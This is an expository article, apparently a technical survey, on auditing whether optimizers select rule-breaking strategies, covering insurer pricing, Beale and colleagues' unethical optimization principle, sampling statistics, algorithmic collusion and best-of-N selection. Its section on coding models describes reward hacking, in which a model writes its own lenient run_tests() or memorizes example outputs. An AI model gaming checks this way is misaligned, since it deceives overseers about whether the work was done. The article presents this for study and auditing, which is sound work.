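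The next test gave each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems produced. This wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, down from 43.0% for the first-stage systems. It missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0% for the first-stage systems and 84.3% for RisCanvi.

An auditor should treat the 91% figure with caution because the 78 systems are not a uniform sample. The search kept only systems with small gaps in error rates, and in which no adverse fact could lower the risk score. The researchers suggest that these restrictions may partly explain the agreement.

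### Rewarding diversity above a score floor

For policies that make a series of decisions, researchers can train a whole group to behave as differently from one another as possible while all of them keep a high score. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) states the problem as

maximize Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ), subject to *S*(πᵢ) ≥ α*S*\* for every *i*.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the floor. An α of 0.95 is the same as a relative tolerance of 5%.

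During training, each policy receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus for differing from the others. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023) explains how a floor on the policy's score controls the weight on that bonus. When the score is above the floor, the weight rises and the policy moves further from the rest. When the score falls below the floor, the weight drops and training favors the ordinary reward again.

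Without the floor, an auditor who used a plain diversity bonus could find violations that the company's optimizer would never have chosen. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies diverse actions within a single policy and finds that such a bonus can rank a varied, low-reward policy above a better one.

The results also depend on how the difference between policies is measured. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes each policy by the average features of the situations it visits, and rewards distance from the nearest other policy. If the insurer's features recorded average prices but not how long customers had stayed, the search could produce ten strategies with different price levels, none of which used price walking. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it trains every policy by trial and error.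 Checking the floor requires repeated runs because chance can make the same policy succeed on one run and fail on the next, as *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* points out. And since the method deliberately pushes policies apart, the share of violators among them does not estimate the share among all near-optimal policies.

### How many draws are enough

If a share *v* of the policies violate the auditor's test, the chance that *n* independent random draws are all clean is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. When *v* is 5% or more, 59 draws will all be clean less than 5% of the time, so 59 clean draws support a violation share below 5% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean draws support a share below about 3/*n* at that confidence level. Supporting a share below 1% takes 299 clean draws, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. An auditor who wants to allow for one violation and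 still support a share below 5% needs 93 draws instead of 59.

A sample can be clean even when some policies in the set break the rule. In the insurer's case, where 2% of the set breaks the rule, 59 uniform draws would all be clean about 30% of the time. The arithmetic assumes that the test never misses a violation. If the test catches only 80% of violators, 59 clean results support the conclusion that violators make up less than 6.25% of the set.

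The draws must be independent as well. Suppose the auditor trains six networks and makes ten perturbed versions of each, for a total of 60. If versions of the same network always comply or violate together, the auditor really has six draws, and six clean draws support only a share below 39%. In less extreme cases, a standard approximation for the effective number of draws is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

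where *m* is the number of versions per network and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 versions are worth about 11 independent draws, and the limit is about 24%. If all 60 came from one network and always behaved alike, they would count as a single draw, which supports only a share below 95%.

Whether draws are independent depends on what they are used to estimate. Fifty-nine training runs on this year's customer data can be independent draws from the policies that data might produce. But they all share the same customers, so as evidence about next year's data they are closer to one draw.

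A larger sample cannot reveal policies that the sampling distribution leaves out. If the auditor samples only linear models, a policy that raises prices only for customers who are both elderly and long-standing may never appear, whether the auditor draws 59 models or 59,000. Policies that the distribution rarely draws cause a similar problem. A uniform sample with no violators could support the conclusion that fewer than 5% of the policies in the insurer's set are violators, even if the insurer's own training produces violators 30% of the time.

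The figure of 59 assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a rule for deciding when to stop while drawing. A company trains one model after another and calculates an upper limit on how much it could expect to gain by training more. The limit holds with high probability even if the company checks it after every model and stops as soon as it is low enough. But it covers only models trained by the same process. If the company finds that training more than 100 models isn't worthwhile, the paper suggests looking for improvements elsewhere in the development process.

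## Why the highest-scoring strategies may contain more violations

A uniform sample can show an auditor how common violations are among the available policies, but an optimizer picks the policy with the highest score. If breaking a rule tends to raise the score, that policy may be much more likely to break the rule than a typical one.

Beale and colleagues call this the *unethical optimization principle*. They argue that, under mild conditions, an AI system that maximizes risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy, unless its objective sufficiently accounts for that risk. Robert MacKay, a co-author, put it more plainly in Axios' *Rooting out AI bias* (2020), saying that if something people will see as unethical brings an advantage, machine learning will quite likely find it. The argument doesn't apply to violations that bring no advantage.

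### Why a violation can look profitable

The argument begins with the gap between the return the optimizer sees and the return the company eventually earns. For a strategy *s*, let *A*(*s*) be the apparent return, which serves as the score. Let *C*(*s*) be the cost of the penalties that may follow if people find out how the strategy works, such as fines, compensation or a boycott. The true return is then

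*T*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) − *C*(*s*) + *Q*(*s*),

where *Q* covers all other forecasting errors.

Beale and colleagues give the example of a 2018 newspaper report that several UK motor insurers quoted appreciably more for a fictitious driver named Mohammed Smith than for one named John Smith, with all other details the same. An optimizer counts the forecast profit from such a pricing rule, but not the fines, legal costs and damage to the insurer's reputation that might follow. Those costs can be large. A *Financial Times* tally they cite puts the penalties on Western banks for misconduct at $276 billion, including $62 billion over payment protection insurance.

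The four researchers call a strategy unethical when *C* is above zero. They assume that *T* − *Q*, the return after penalties with forecasting error removed, has the same distribution for violating and compliant strategies. Since *A* equals (*T* − *Q*) + *C*, and *C* is positive only for violating strategies, their apparent return is higher on average, by an amount Δ. Penalties also vary among violating strategies, which under mild conditions spreads their apparent returns more widely. Their standard deviation is 1 + γ times that of compliant strategies, so a γ of 0.2 means a 20% wider spread.

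The assumption about *T* − *Q* is strong because it implies that penalties on average exactly cancel the extra profit from violations, which nothing guarantees. But the later steps need only a positive Δ or γ, and any violation that raises profit before penalties gives a positive Δ. If higher renewal prices add £20 a year to the forecast profit per customer, they do so whether the expected fine is £5 or £50. A violation caused by a mistake may not raise profit, for instance if an insurer overcharges one postcode because of bad data and loses customers there. A reviewer would therefore have to measure Δ and γ for the rule in question.

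### From a small share to a likely choice

Let η be the violation share among all the strategies available, and let *p_U* be the probability that the highest-scoring strategy is a violator. If violations had no effect on the score, the two would be equal. The *unethical odds ratio*, written Υ (capital upsilon), measures how far apart they are:

Υ = [*p_U* / (1 − *p_U*)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

Suppose the share of strategies that are violators, η, is 5% and Υ is 10. The odds of picking a violator at random are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The odds that the optimizer picks one are 10 times higher, about 0.53, which is a probability of about 35%. If η is 1%, the same Υ gives a probability of about 9%. Both η and Υ depend on the sampling distribution, for the same reason that two auditors of the same insurer could report violation shares of 2% and 30%.

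### What happens when the search gets larger

The size of Υ depends on how quickly high scores become rare, which is described by the *tail* of the distribution. Extreme scores are very rare in a Gaussian (normal) distribution, which has a light tail, and less rare in a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail.

In the simplest model, the optimizer draws *S* strategies independently and keeps the one with the highest apparent return. It chooses a violator when the best of the η*S* violating strategies beats the best of the (1 − η)*S* compliant ones. Suppose returns are Gaussian and η is 10%. The table shows a typical best score for each group, defined as the level that one member of the group exceeds on average. Scores are measured from the mean of the compliant strategies, in units of their standard deviation.

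| Strategies searched | Best compliant | Best violating if γ = 0.2, Δ = 0 | Best violating if γ = 0, Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.59 |
| 1 million | 4.73 | 5.12 | 4.76 |
| 100 million | 5.59 | 6.24 | 5.70 |

Compliant strategies outnumber violating ones nine to one, which gives them more chances of an exceptional score. But this advantage shrinks as the search grows, from 0.60 at 10,000 strategies to 0.39 at 100 million when the two groups have equal distributions. A 20% wider spread adds more to a group's best score as the search grows, because that score lies further above the average. Each group's best score also varies less by chance in a larger search. As *S* grows without limit, *p_U* therefore tends to 1 if either Δ or γ is positive, however small η is.

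Other light-tailed distributions behave slightly differently. If returns are exponential or log-normal, *p_U* tends to 1 whenever γ is positive. If returns are exponential and violating strategies have only a higher average, Υ tends to a finite value. If returns have an upper limit, any advantage that raises the limit for violating strategies eventually makes one of them the highest scorer.

For Pareto returns, the chance that a compliant strategy scores above *x* is *x*^(−ν), where a smaller ν means a fatter tail. A violating strategy's returns are 1 + γ times as spread out, so its chance of scoring above a high *x* is

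[*x* / (1 + γ)]^(−ν) = (1 + γ)^ν × *x*^(−ν).

At every high level, then, a violating strategy is (1 + γ)^ν times as likely as a compliant one to exceed it. That ratio doesn't depend on *x*, so searching further doesn't increase it. The fixed difference Δ becomes negligible next to scores that large. In the limit,

Υ = (1 + γ)^ν.

For ν = 7, Beale and colleagues give an Υ of about 1.4 when γ is 0.05 and about 17 when γ is 0.5. If 5% of strategies are violators, the optimizer picks one about 7% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second. Fat tails therefore limit the effect, but it can still be large. Beale and colleagues advise regulators to sample the strategies and check whether the returns are fat-tailed. If they aren't, the "optimal" strategies are likely to be unethical whatever the value of η.

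That advice relies on the limiting value of *p_U*, which a real search may not be near. Student's *t* distribution with 12 degrees of freedom has a tail like a Pareto distribution with ν = 12. For this distribution, with η at 10%, γ at 0.2 and Δ at zero, the limiting *p_U* is about 50%, but it was 34% in a simulated search of 10,000 strategies.

### Inspecting the top of the ranking

An auditor who suspects that violations collect at the top can look there first, as Beale and colleagues recommend, and have people label only the *k* highest-ranked strategies in a sample as violating or compliant. The auditor can also use the violation share among those *k*, written *p̂*, to estimate how common violations are overall:

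η̂ = *p̂* / [(1 − *p̂*)Υ + *p̂*].

This is the definition of Υ rearranged, with *p̂* in place of *p_U*. If Υ is 10 and 35% of the top strategies are violators, the estimate is about 5%, as in the earlier example.

Applying the formula to the paper's own simulation reveals a flaw. For each combination of a distribution, Δ and γ, the researchers generated 10,000 samples of 10,000 strategies, 10% of them violators, and examined the top 200 in each sample. The first three result columns below are theirs. The last column applies the formula, where Υ comes from the simulated *p_U* and *p̂* is the average share of violators in the top 200. A correct formula would give 10% in every row.

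| Returns | Δ | γ | *p_U* | Violators in top 200 | Estimate of *p_U* from fitted tails | η̂ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 10.2% | 10.0% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0 | 41.4% | 25.7% | 47.7% | 5.2% |
| Normal | 0 | 0.2 | 54.0% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 2.3% |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.2 | 86.8% | 38.6% | 90.3% | 1.1% |
| t12 | 0 | 0 | 9.8% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
| t12 | 0.5 | 0 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 25.4% | 10.5% |
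| t12 | 0 | 0.2 | 33.7% | 18.3% | 37.6% | 4.7% |
| t12 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50.1% | 32.1% | 58.4% | 5.0% |
| t4 | 0 | 0 | 9.7% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| t4 | 0.5 | 0 | 11.8% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| t4 | 0 | 0.2 | 17.9% | 15.7% | 21.0% | 8.7% |
| t4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20.7% | 22.8% | 24.3% | 11.2% |

The worst case is the normal distribution with both advantages. The winner is a violator 86.8% of the time, which makes Υ about 59, but only 38.6% of the top 200 are violators. An auditor who put 59 and 38.6% into the formula would estimate η at about 1%, when the true value is 10%.

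The error comes from using one odds ratio for two different groups. An Υ of 59 describes the single best strategy out of 10,000, but the top 200 are the best 2%, where violating strategies have a much weaker advantage. The odds ratio for the top 200 is only about 5.7, and using that value in the formula gives the correct 10%. But calculating that odds ratio requires already knowing η. The version published in July 2020 keeps the formula from the November 2019 preprint and adds the t4 results, where the error is small because the odds ratio changes less between the top 2% and the single best strategy.

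An auditor would get a better estimate of η by inspecting strategies drawn at random. If 10% of strategies are violators, inspecting 200 at random gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the auditor doesn't need to know Υ. If 39% of the top 200 are violators but only 10% of a random 200 are, violators tend to score higher.

The appendix to the paper contains a better method, shown in the table as the estimate from fitted tails. It estimates *p_U*, the chance that the winner is a violator. The auditor first notes the score of the 201st strategy and calculates how far each of the top 200 exceeds it. A *generalized Pareto distribution*, a standard model for such excesses, gives the chance that an excess is larger than *x* as

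(1 + ξ*x*/τ)^(−1/ξ),

where ξ describes how fat the tail is and τ sets the scale. The auditor fits one ξ for all 200 strategies but separate values of τ for the violating and compliant ones. Simulating many top groups from the fitted distributions then shows how often the best strategy is a violator.

In the worst case for the simple formula, this method gives 90.3%, close to the true 86.8%. For normal and t12 returns with a positive Δ or γ, it usually comes closer to *p_U* than the raw share in the top 200 does. For t4 returns, neither method is consistently better. But its average estimate is too high in every row, including those where violations bring no advantage. Beale and colleagues also report that the estimate can vary greatly between samples, although inspecting 500 strategies instead of 200 reduces the variation.

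The same fit can test whether violating strategies have an advantage, since an advantage makes their τ larger. With normal returns and both advantages, the test detected the difference in 90% of samples. With only the wider spread, it did so in 46%. With t4 returns, it did so in at most 7%, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms. Finding no significant difference among fat-tailed returns is therefore very weak evidence that violating strategies have no advantage.

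### Near-copies and independent attempts

All these calculations treat strategies as independent draws, but similar strategies tend to earn similar returns. If the insurer's optimizer tries the loyalty strategy with renewal increases of 8.0%, 8.1% and 8.2%, those three versions don't count as three independent chances at a record profit.

Beale and colleagues suggest replacing *S* with an effective number of independent strategies. They start from the probability that one strategy's return is extreme given that another's is, which approaches a limit, χ, as the threshold for "extreme" rises. The two strategies then count as roughly 2 − χ independent ones, ranging from one if their extremes always coincide to two if their extremes are unrelated. Estimating χ for pairs at increasing distances shows how far apart strategies must be before their extremes are independent.

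To illustrate, they drew 1,001 independent Gaussian values, placed them at equal intervals along a line, and joined them with straight segments. Measuring the height of these segments at steps of a tenth of an interval gives about 10,000 scores. The extremes stopped being related at a distance of about one interval, so an auditor could treat scores taken two intervals apart as independent. The 10,000 scores are therefore equivalent to at most about 1,000 independent ones.

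This correction makes the search effectively smaller, which slows the approach to the limit but doesn't change it. But it requires measuring the distance between strategies, and there's no obvious way to do that for two neural networks that set prices. It also assumes that dependence is similar everywhere. If the 1,000 violating strategies in the simulation were all minor variations on ten ideas, then with Δ at 0.5 and γ at 0.2, the typical best violating score would fall from 4.2 to 2.0, below the best compliant score of 3.7. Violating strategies would then rarely win, even though they would still make up 10% of the list. Near-copies among the compliant strategies would have the opposite effect.

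Real optimizers also don't draw strategies at random. Most improve a starting strategy in small steps, so the starting point can matter more than the tail of the score distribution. An auditor can use the theory to predict that a large random search would select a strategy with violations, but finding out what the company's own optimizer does requires running it.

### Penalties, labels and rules

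In this argument, "unethical" means carrying a risk of a penalty. A harmful practice that nobody will ever punish therefore counts as ethical, while a harmless one that might provoke a boycott counts as unethical. A compliance reviewer looks for rule-breaking, which may overlap with neither harm nor the risk of a penalty. The calculations work equally well if the reviewer sorts strategies by whether they break a rule, but the original reason for expecting a positive Δ no longer applies, because it came from the omitted penalties. The reviewer can still expect a positive Δ for price walking, because firms adopted the practice when it was legal and it raised their margins. For other rules, the reviewer can find out whether violations bring an advantage only by comparing scores. The paper also suggests replacing the two categories with degrees based on the likely size of the penalty, which would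 let a reviewer separate technical breaches from serious ones.

The procedure also assumes that people can label strategies correctly. Suppose inspectors miss 20% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of compliant strategies. In the simulation's worst case, the true violation rate is 38.6% in the top 200 and 10% in a random sample. The inspectors would flag about 34% and 12.5% respectively, so the difference would still be clear. But if only 1% of strategies were violators, inspectors would flag nearly 6% of a random sample, and most of those flags would be false. For a precise rule such as the UK ban on price walking, automated quote comparisons avoid much of the problem. Rules about fairness or intent require more judgement.

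### What if the score already includes penalties?

A sensible company might subtract expected fines from forecast profit. That would seem to remove the advantage of violations, and the principle explicitly exempts objectives that allow sufficiently for the risk. *'Hard AI Crime'*, a legal analysis of deterrence, gives some reason to expect AI systems to respond to such a deduction. It argues that systems built to maximize a performance measure fit the economic model of a rational offender better than people do.

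But the company has to estimate the penalties, and its estimates will contain errors. Suppose they are right on average, so that Δ is zero, but too low for some violating strategies and too high for others. The optimizer then tends to choose strategies whose penalties the company underestimated. If the errors are independent of other returns and their standard deviation is about two-thirds that of those returns, γ is 0.2. With normally distributed returns, these errors alone led to a violating strategy winning in 54% of simulated searches.

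Deducting more than the expected penalty helps, but it helps less as the search covers more strategies. Suppose the company takes an extra 0.5 standard deviations off the score of every violating strategy, so that Δ is −0.5, while γ remains 0.2. With 10,000 strategies, the typical best violating score is 3.2, compared with 3.7 for the best compliant one. With a million, the scores are 4.6 and 4.7. With 100 million, they are 5.7 and 5.6, so the best violating strategy typically scores higher than the best compliant one.

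*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes several answers and a second model, the *reward model*, picks the one with the highest score. If the scoring errors are Gaussian but larger for some kinds of answer than for others, then as the number of answers grows, the winner increasingly comes from the kind with the largest errors, even if that kind's true quality is below average. The paper's name for the general result is "scale beats shift".

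Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, using the same contest between the best scores of two groups. Their groups are correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and programming problems. If the scores are Gaussian, with means μ and standard deviations σ, and incorrect answers have the lower mean but the wider spread, generating more answers first helps and then hurts. A rough estimate of the turning point is

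*n*\* = exp[(μ_correct − μ_incorrect)² / (2(σ_incorrect − σ_correct)²)].

If correct answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.25, the turning point is about 3,000 answers. The formula ignores how common each group is, so it gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. When the researchers used six real reward models to score 10,000 answers to each problem, correct answers had a higher average score, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more.

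Fitting two overlapping Gaussian distributions to the scores gives an estimate of the turning point without labels, assuming that the distribution with the higher average contains the correct answers. An auditor looking for violations couldn't safely make that assumption, because the violating strategies may have the higher average.

Beale and colleagues also suggest that a company exclude violating strategies before ranking the rest, so that it doesn't have to estimate penalties. However, any violating strategy that the company's test misses stays in the ranking and keeps whatever advantage it has.

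### Heavy-tailed errors in reward

Later work on AI training seems at first to contradict the result about tails. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split a reward into true value and error, and study what happens to the value as the reward becomes very high. If the error is independent of the value and has a light tail, the expected value rises without limit. If the error has a much fatter tail than the value, the expected value falls back to its ordinary average, so selecting for reward achieves nothing. In Beale and colleagues' model, by contrast, light tails lead to near-certain violation and fat tails limit the risk.

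Kwa and colleagues ask which component of a high reward is responsible for it. If errors are fat-tailed and value is not, an extreme reward is almost always due to an extreme error. Beale and colleagues instead ask which group of strategies an extreme score comes from when both groups have tails of the same shape. If the violating group had a fatter tail than the compliant group, their model would also predict that a violating strategy will score highest in every sufficiently large search. An auditor therefore needs to know how the two groups' tails compare, because a fat tail in the pooled returns is reassuring only if the violating strategies aren't producing it.

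Whether light-tailed errors are safe also depends on whether they are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which value has a standard normal distribution. Policies with a value between −1 and 1 have Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other policies have no error. Every tail is light and the errors average zero at every level of value, yet the expected value tends to zero as the reward grows. The mediocre policies get the highest scores because their scores are more spread out, which is the effect of a positive γ.

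Two papers on *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, show how much this dependence matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. Long tails make it more likely that pursuing the measure harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. When the goal and the gap are both Gaussian and the goal varies more, pursuing the measure still advances the goal, although the correlation between the measure and the goal disappears at the extremes. In a second example, the gap is fat-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is poorly met. Pursuing the measure then drives the goal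 to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail of the gap is thinner.

Evidence about real reward models is more reassuring than the theory. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails, though the results for one model were ambiguous on random text. They add that errors in practice are probably not independent of value. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, comparing the accuracy of the highest-scoring eighth of answers with the average accuracy. The top answers were less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them in programming. In those six, limiting the number of answers to choose from raised accuracy by about nine percentage points on held-out data.

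Developers build these reward models to score correct answers higher, so the top-ranked answers are usually better than average. An insurer's profit forecast isn't built to score compliant prices higher, so the same result is less likely to hold there. An auditor can still use the method, comparing the share of violations at the top of a ranking with the share overall.

Gui and colleagues also show that a sample can't establish what would happen in a larger search. In the earlier example of the company that deducts more than the expected penalty, with Δ at −0.5, γ at 0.2 and η at 10%, an auditor who draws 10,000 strategies would find that about 8% of the top 200 are violators. This is slightly below the overall share, so the auditor might conclude that the score discourages violations. But if the company's optimizer searched the equivalent of 100 million independent strategies, it would choose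 a violator about 70% of the time.

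## Repeating the training run: pricing algorithms and language models

An auditor can find out most directly what a company's optimizer tends to produce by rerunning the company's *training recipe* (the starting model, data, reward, settings and data order) with different random seeds and counting how many runs end in a violation.

### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

Economists have used this design on simulated sellers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing programs compete in a simulated market until their behaviour settled. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. The programs were not instructed to cooperate, could not communicate, and had no prior information about the market.

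The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program could charge 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each side had charged. That gave 225 possible situations, and 3,375 combinations of a situation and a next price. For each combination, the program kept an estimate, *Q*, of the long-run profit. After every period it updated the estimate it had just used:

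new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit this period + δ × best *Q* in the new situation).

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets the weight given to future profits. The programs began by choosing prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest *Q*. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods.

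The researchers measured profit gain, which is 0% if the programs earn what they would under ordinary competition and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist. Across a grid of 10,000 learning settings, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across sessions.

High prices could mean that the programs had not learned that undercutting was profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both returned to their old prices over several periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money for the program that made them.

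The two programs settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices moved in cycles. Each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's in only about half of the sessions. An auditor's violation share would therefore depend heavily on what counted as a violation. It would be close to 100% if any price above the competitive level counted, and about 50% if both programs also had to be playing best replies. It might be zero under antitrust policy, which the researchers note typically targets only explicit agreements.

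### Do the pricing results carry over to real markets?

At the middle of the grid, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to learn, or 97 years if prices change hourly, so one objection is that they learned too slowly to matter. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced the table of estimates with neural networks, which learn about neighbouring prices whenever they learn about one price. Frick trained 100 pairs from different seeds for 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices.

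The faster programs colluded less reliably. Their profit gains ranged from 10% to 60%, with a mean of about 30%, and only 36% of forced price cuts were unprofitable. That share was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little to gain from a cut. An unprofitable cut is therefore a sign of collusion only if prices are also high. Frick examines the cases where cuts were unprofitable more closely and finds that retaliation does support the high prices there, but warns against treating those cases as typical of all runs. Firms are also less likely to deploy a program that never settles, so the share among all runs may differ from the share among runs that a firm would use.

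The outcome also depends on the algorithm. When Frick tried another common training method, profit gains passed 80% within about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices, but the programs charged high prices whatever the rival did. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning programs can also settle on high prices that aren't necessarily in each firm's own interest. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), firms repeatedly estimate demand with a flawed model and set the price that looks best. Their prices become correlated and end up above competitive levels, even though each firm experiments independently. An auditor who looked only for retaliation could miss all these cases.

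Other researchers doubt that the original setup represents real companies. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports that many results in the standard setup depend heavily on the choice of parameters. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning programs that explore enough don't collude, and there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. A thousand sessions can measure a recipe's violation share precisely even if no company uses that recipe.

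An auditor who reruns a real company's recipe avoids that problem but still has to decide what the competitors do. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that earlier studies almost always gave every firm the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites a finding that collusion broke down when programs met opponents they hadn't trained with. Evidence from German petrol stations also suggests that competitors matter, since margins in local duopolies rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the insurer's strategy learns from a live market, rerunning its code against one assumed set of rivals samples only the policies it would learn against those rivals.

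### When a coding model starts to cheat

Training a language model to write code avoids the problem of rivals, since the model practises on a fixed set of problems. It has a different problem, *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied when hacking takes over during training. They rewarded each answer with

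*r* = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [it passes the real tests or the loophole check],

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A correct solution and a successful cheat both earned 3.5.

In most runs, the instructions said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but didn't show the function. A model could write its own version that accepted wrong answers, and the loophole check would run that version. In the other runs, the model saw a few example tests and could earn the full reward by passing only those, so it could memorize the expected outputs instead of solving the problem.

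The researchers collected 325 training runs covering 33 recipes, with models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs produced over 19.3 million answers and took about 9,000 hours on A100 graphics processors (GPUs). For each run, they recorded the *onset* of hacking, the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers were hacks.

Onset varied between runs of the same recipe and between recipes that started from the same model. Sampling more answers per problem could make onset earlier, probably because the model then finds a rare cheat sooner. Putting the easiest problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. A model that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach onset earlier, so testing the starting model was a poor substitute for running the training.

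Because hacking takes over partway through training, the violation share depends on when the company stops training. Suppose ten runs of a recipe reach the onset of hacking at steps 80, 90 and so on up to 170. A company that stops at step 100 has a 3 in 10 chance of deploying a model that mostly hacks, and one that stops at step 150 has an 8 in 10 chance.

### Simulating the runs

Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict onset without running the training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the model's next answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it draws answers from those probabilities, works out which ones the reward would reinforce, and updates the probabilities for every problem. In simplified form,

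new probabilities ∝ *a* × old probabilities + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the answers just drawn. The multiplier *a* strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The added term *b* lets a rewarded cheat on one problem make cheating more likely on others. The simulator learns both from a few real *reference runs*.

In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with one recipe. They simulated 100 runs of the larger model for each of eight recipes and compared the median onset for each recipe with that of real runs not used to fit the simulator. As a benchmark, they predicted the median onset of five real runs from five other real runs of the same recipe. The table shows the average errors.

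| Recipe for the larger model | Error of the simulator | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, version 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, version 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 answers per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 answers per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
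| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

This doesn't make the simulator more realistic than real training. The last column compares two groups of five runs of the same recipe, so it shows how much a median of five varies by chance. The simulator's median varies less because it comes from 100 runs, which each take little compute. The zeros are probably uninformative, because the researchers assign the final training step to any run that never reaches onset, and both methods would be exactly right if no run reached it. Without the row of zeros, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

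A small error in onset can also cause a large error in the violation share. In the ten-run example, the median onset is step 125, so an 11.3% error is about 14 steps. If the simulator placed every onset 14 steps too late, it would predict that 3 in 10 runs are mostly hacking at step 120, when the correct number is 5 in 10.

The simulator may be more useful for comparing recipes. Its ranking of the eight recipes by onset correlated at 0.85 with the real ranking, compared with 0.67 for the ranking from five real runs. Deng and colleagues also used it to choose four new orders for the training problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. With that delay, a company could finish training before the onset of hacking, although cheating would still earn reward.

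The simulator can predict only the kinds of hacking that people have already defined and labelled. It would count a new kind of cheating as "correct" or "other". The labels can also miss a known loophole. In the runs with visible examples, an answer counted as a hack only if it failed every hidden test, so an answer that passed the examples and a few hidden tests could earn the full reward and still count as "other".

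### Repeating only the last stage

Large models go through several stages of training, and an auditor can save time by repeating only the last one. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* why the exact data for that stage matter. They invented a shipping office in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. In a middle stage of training, some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a fairness charter, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both approaches lead to the same choice.

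When the researchers tested their largest model on cases where the approaches differ, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time and the cost version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. They then retrained the charter version after replacing 164 (2%) of the final-stage examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew. The retrained version followed the charter only 13% of the time, but answered questions about the charter much as before. An auditor who reran the last stage with a slightly different copy of the data could therefore get a very different violation share.

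Baines and colleagues also repeated the last stage several times from the same partly trained 12-billion-parameter models. They plot the results but don't summarize how much the repeated runs varied. Most of their other results come from a single run per condition, because repeating the middle stage would have cost too much.

Their control models give a rough idea of the variation between runs. These models read four different amounts of unrelated text in the middle stage and then went through the same final stage. They followed the charter in 18% to 29% of cases at 12 billion parameters and in 26% to 43% at 27 billion, with no steady trend. Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions, so sampling error in the test explains little of the spread, although the amount of text may explain some of it. The fall from 90% to 13% is far larger than this spread, but a ten-point difference between two single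 runs would be weak evidence that their recipes differ.

### Best-of-n as a cheap probe

An auditor can also find out what a score favors without training anything, by using best-of-*n* selection. The auditor draws *n* answers from the company's language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Repeating this with larger *n* shows what stronger optimization of the same score would tend to favor.

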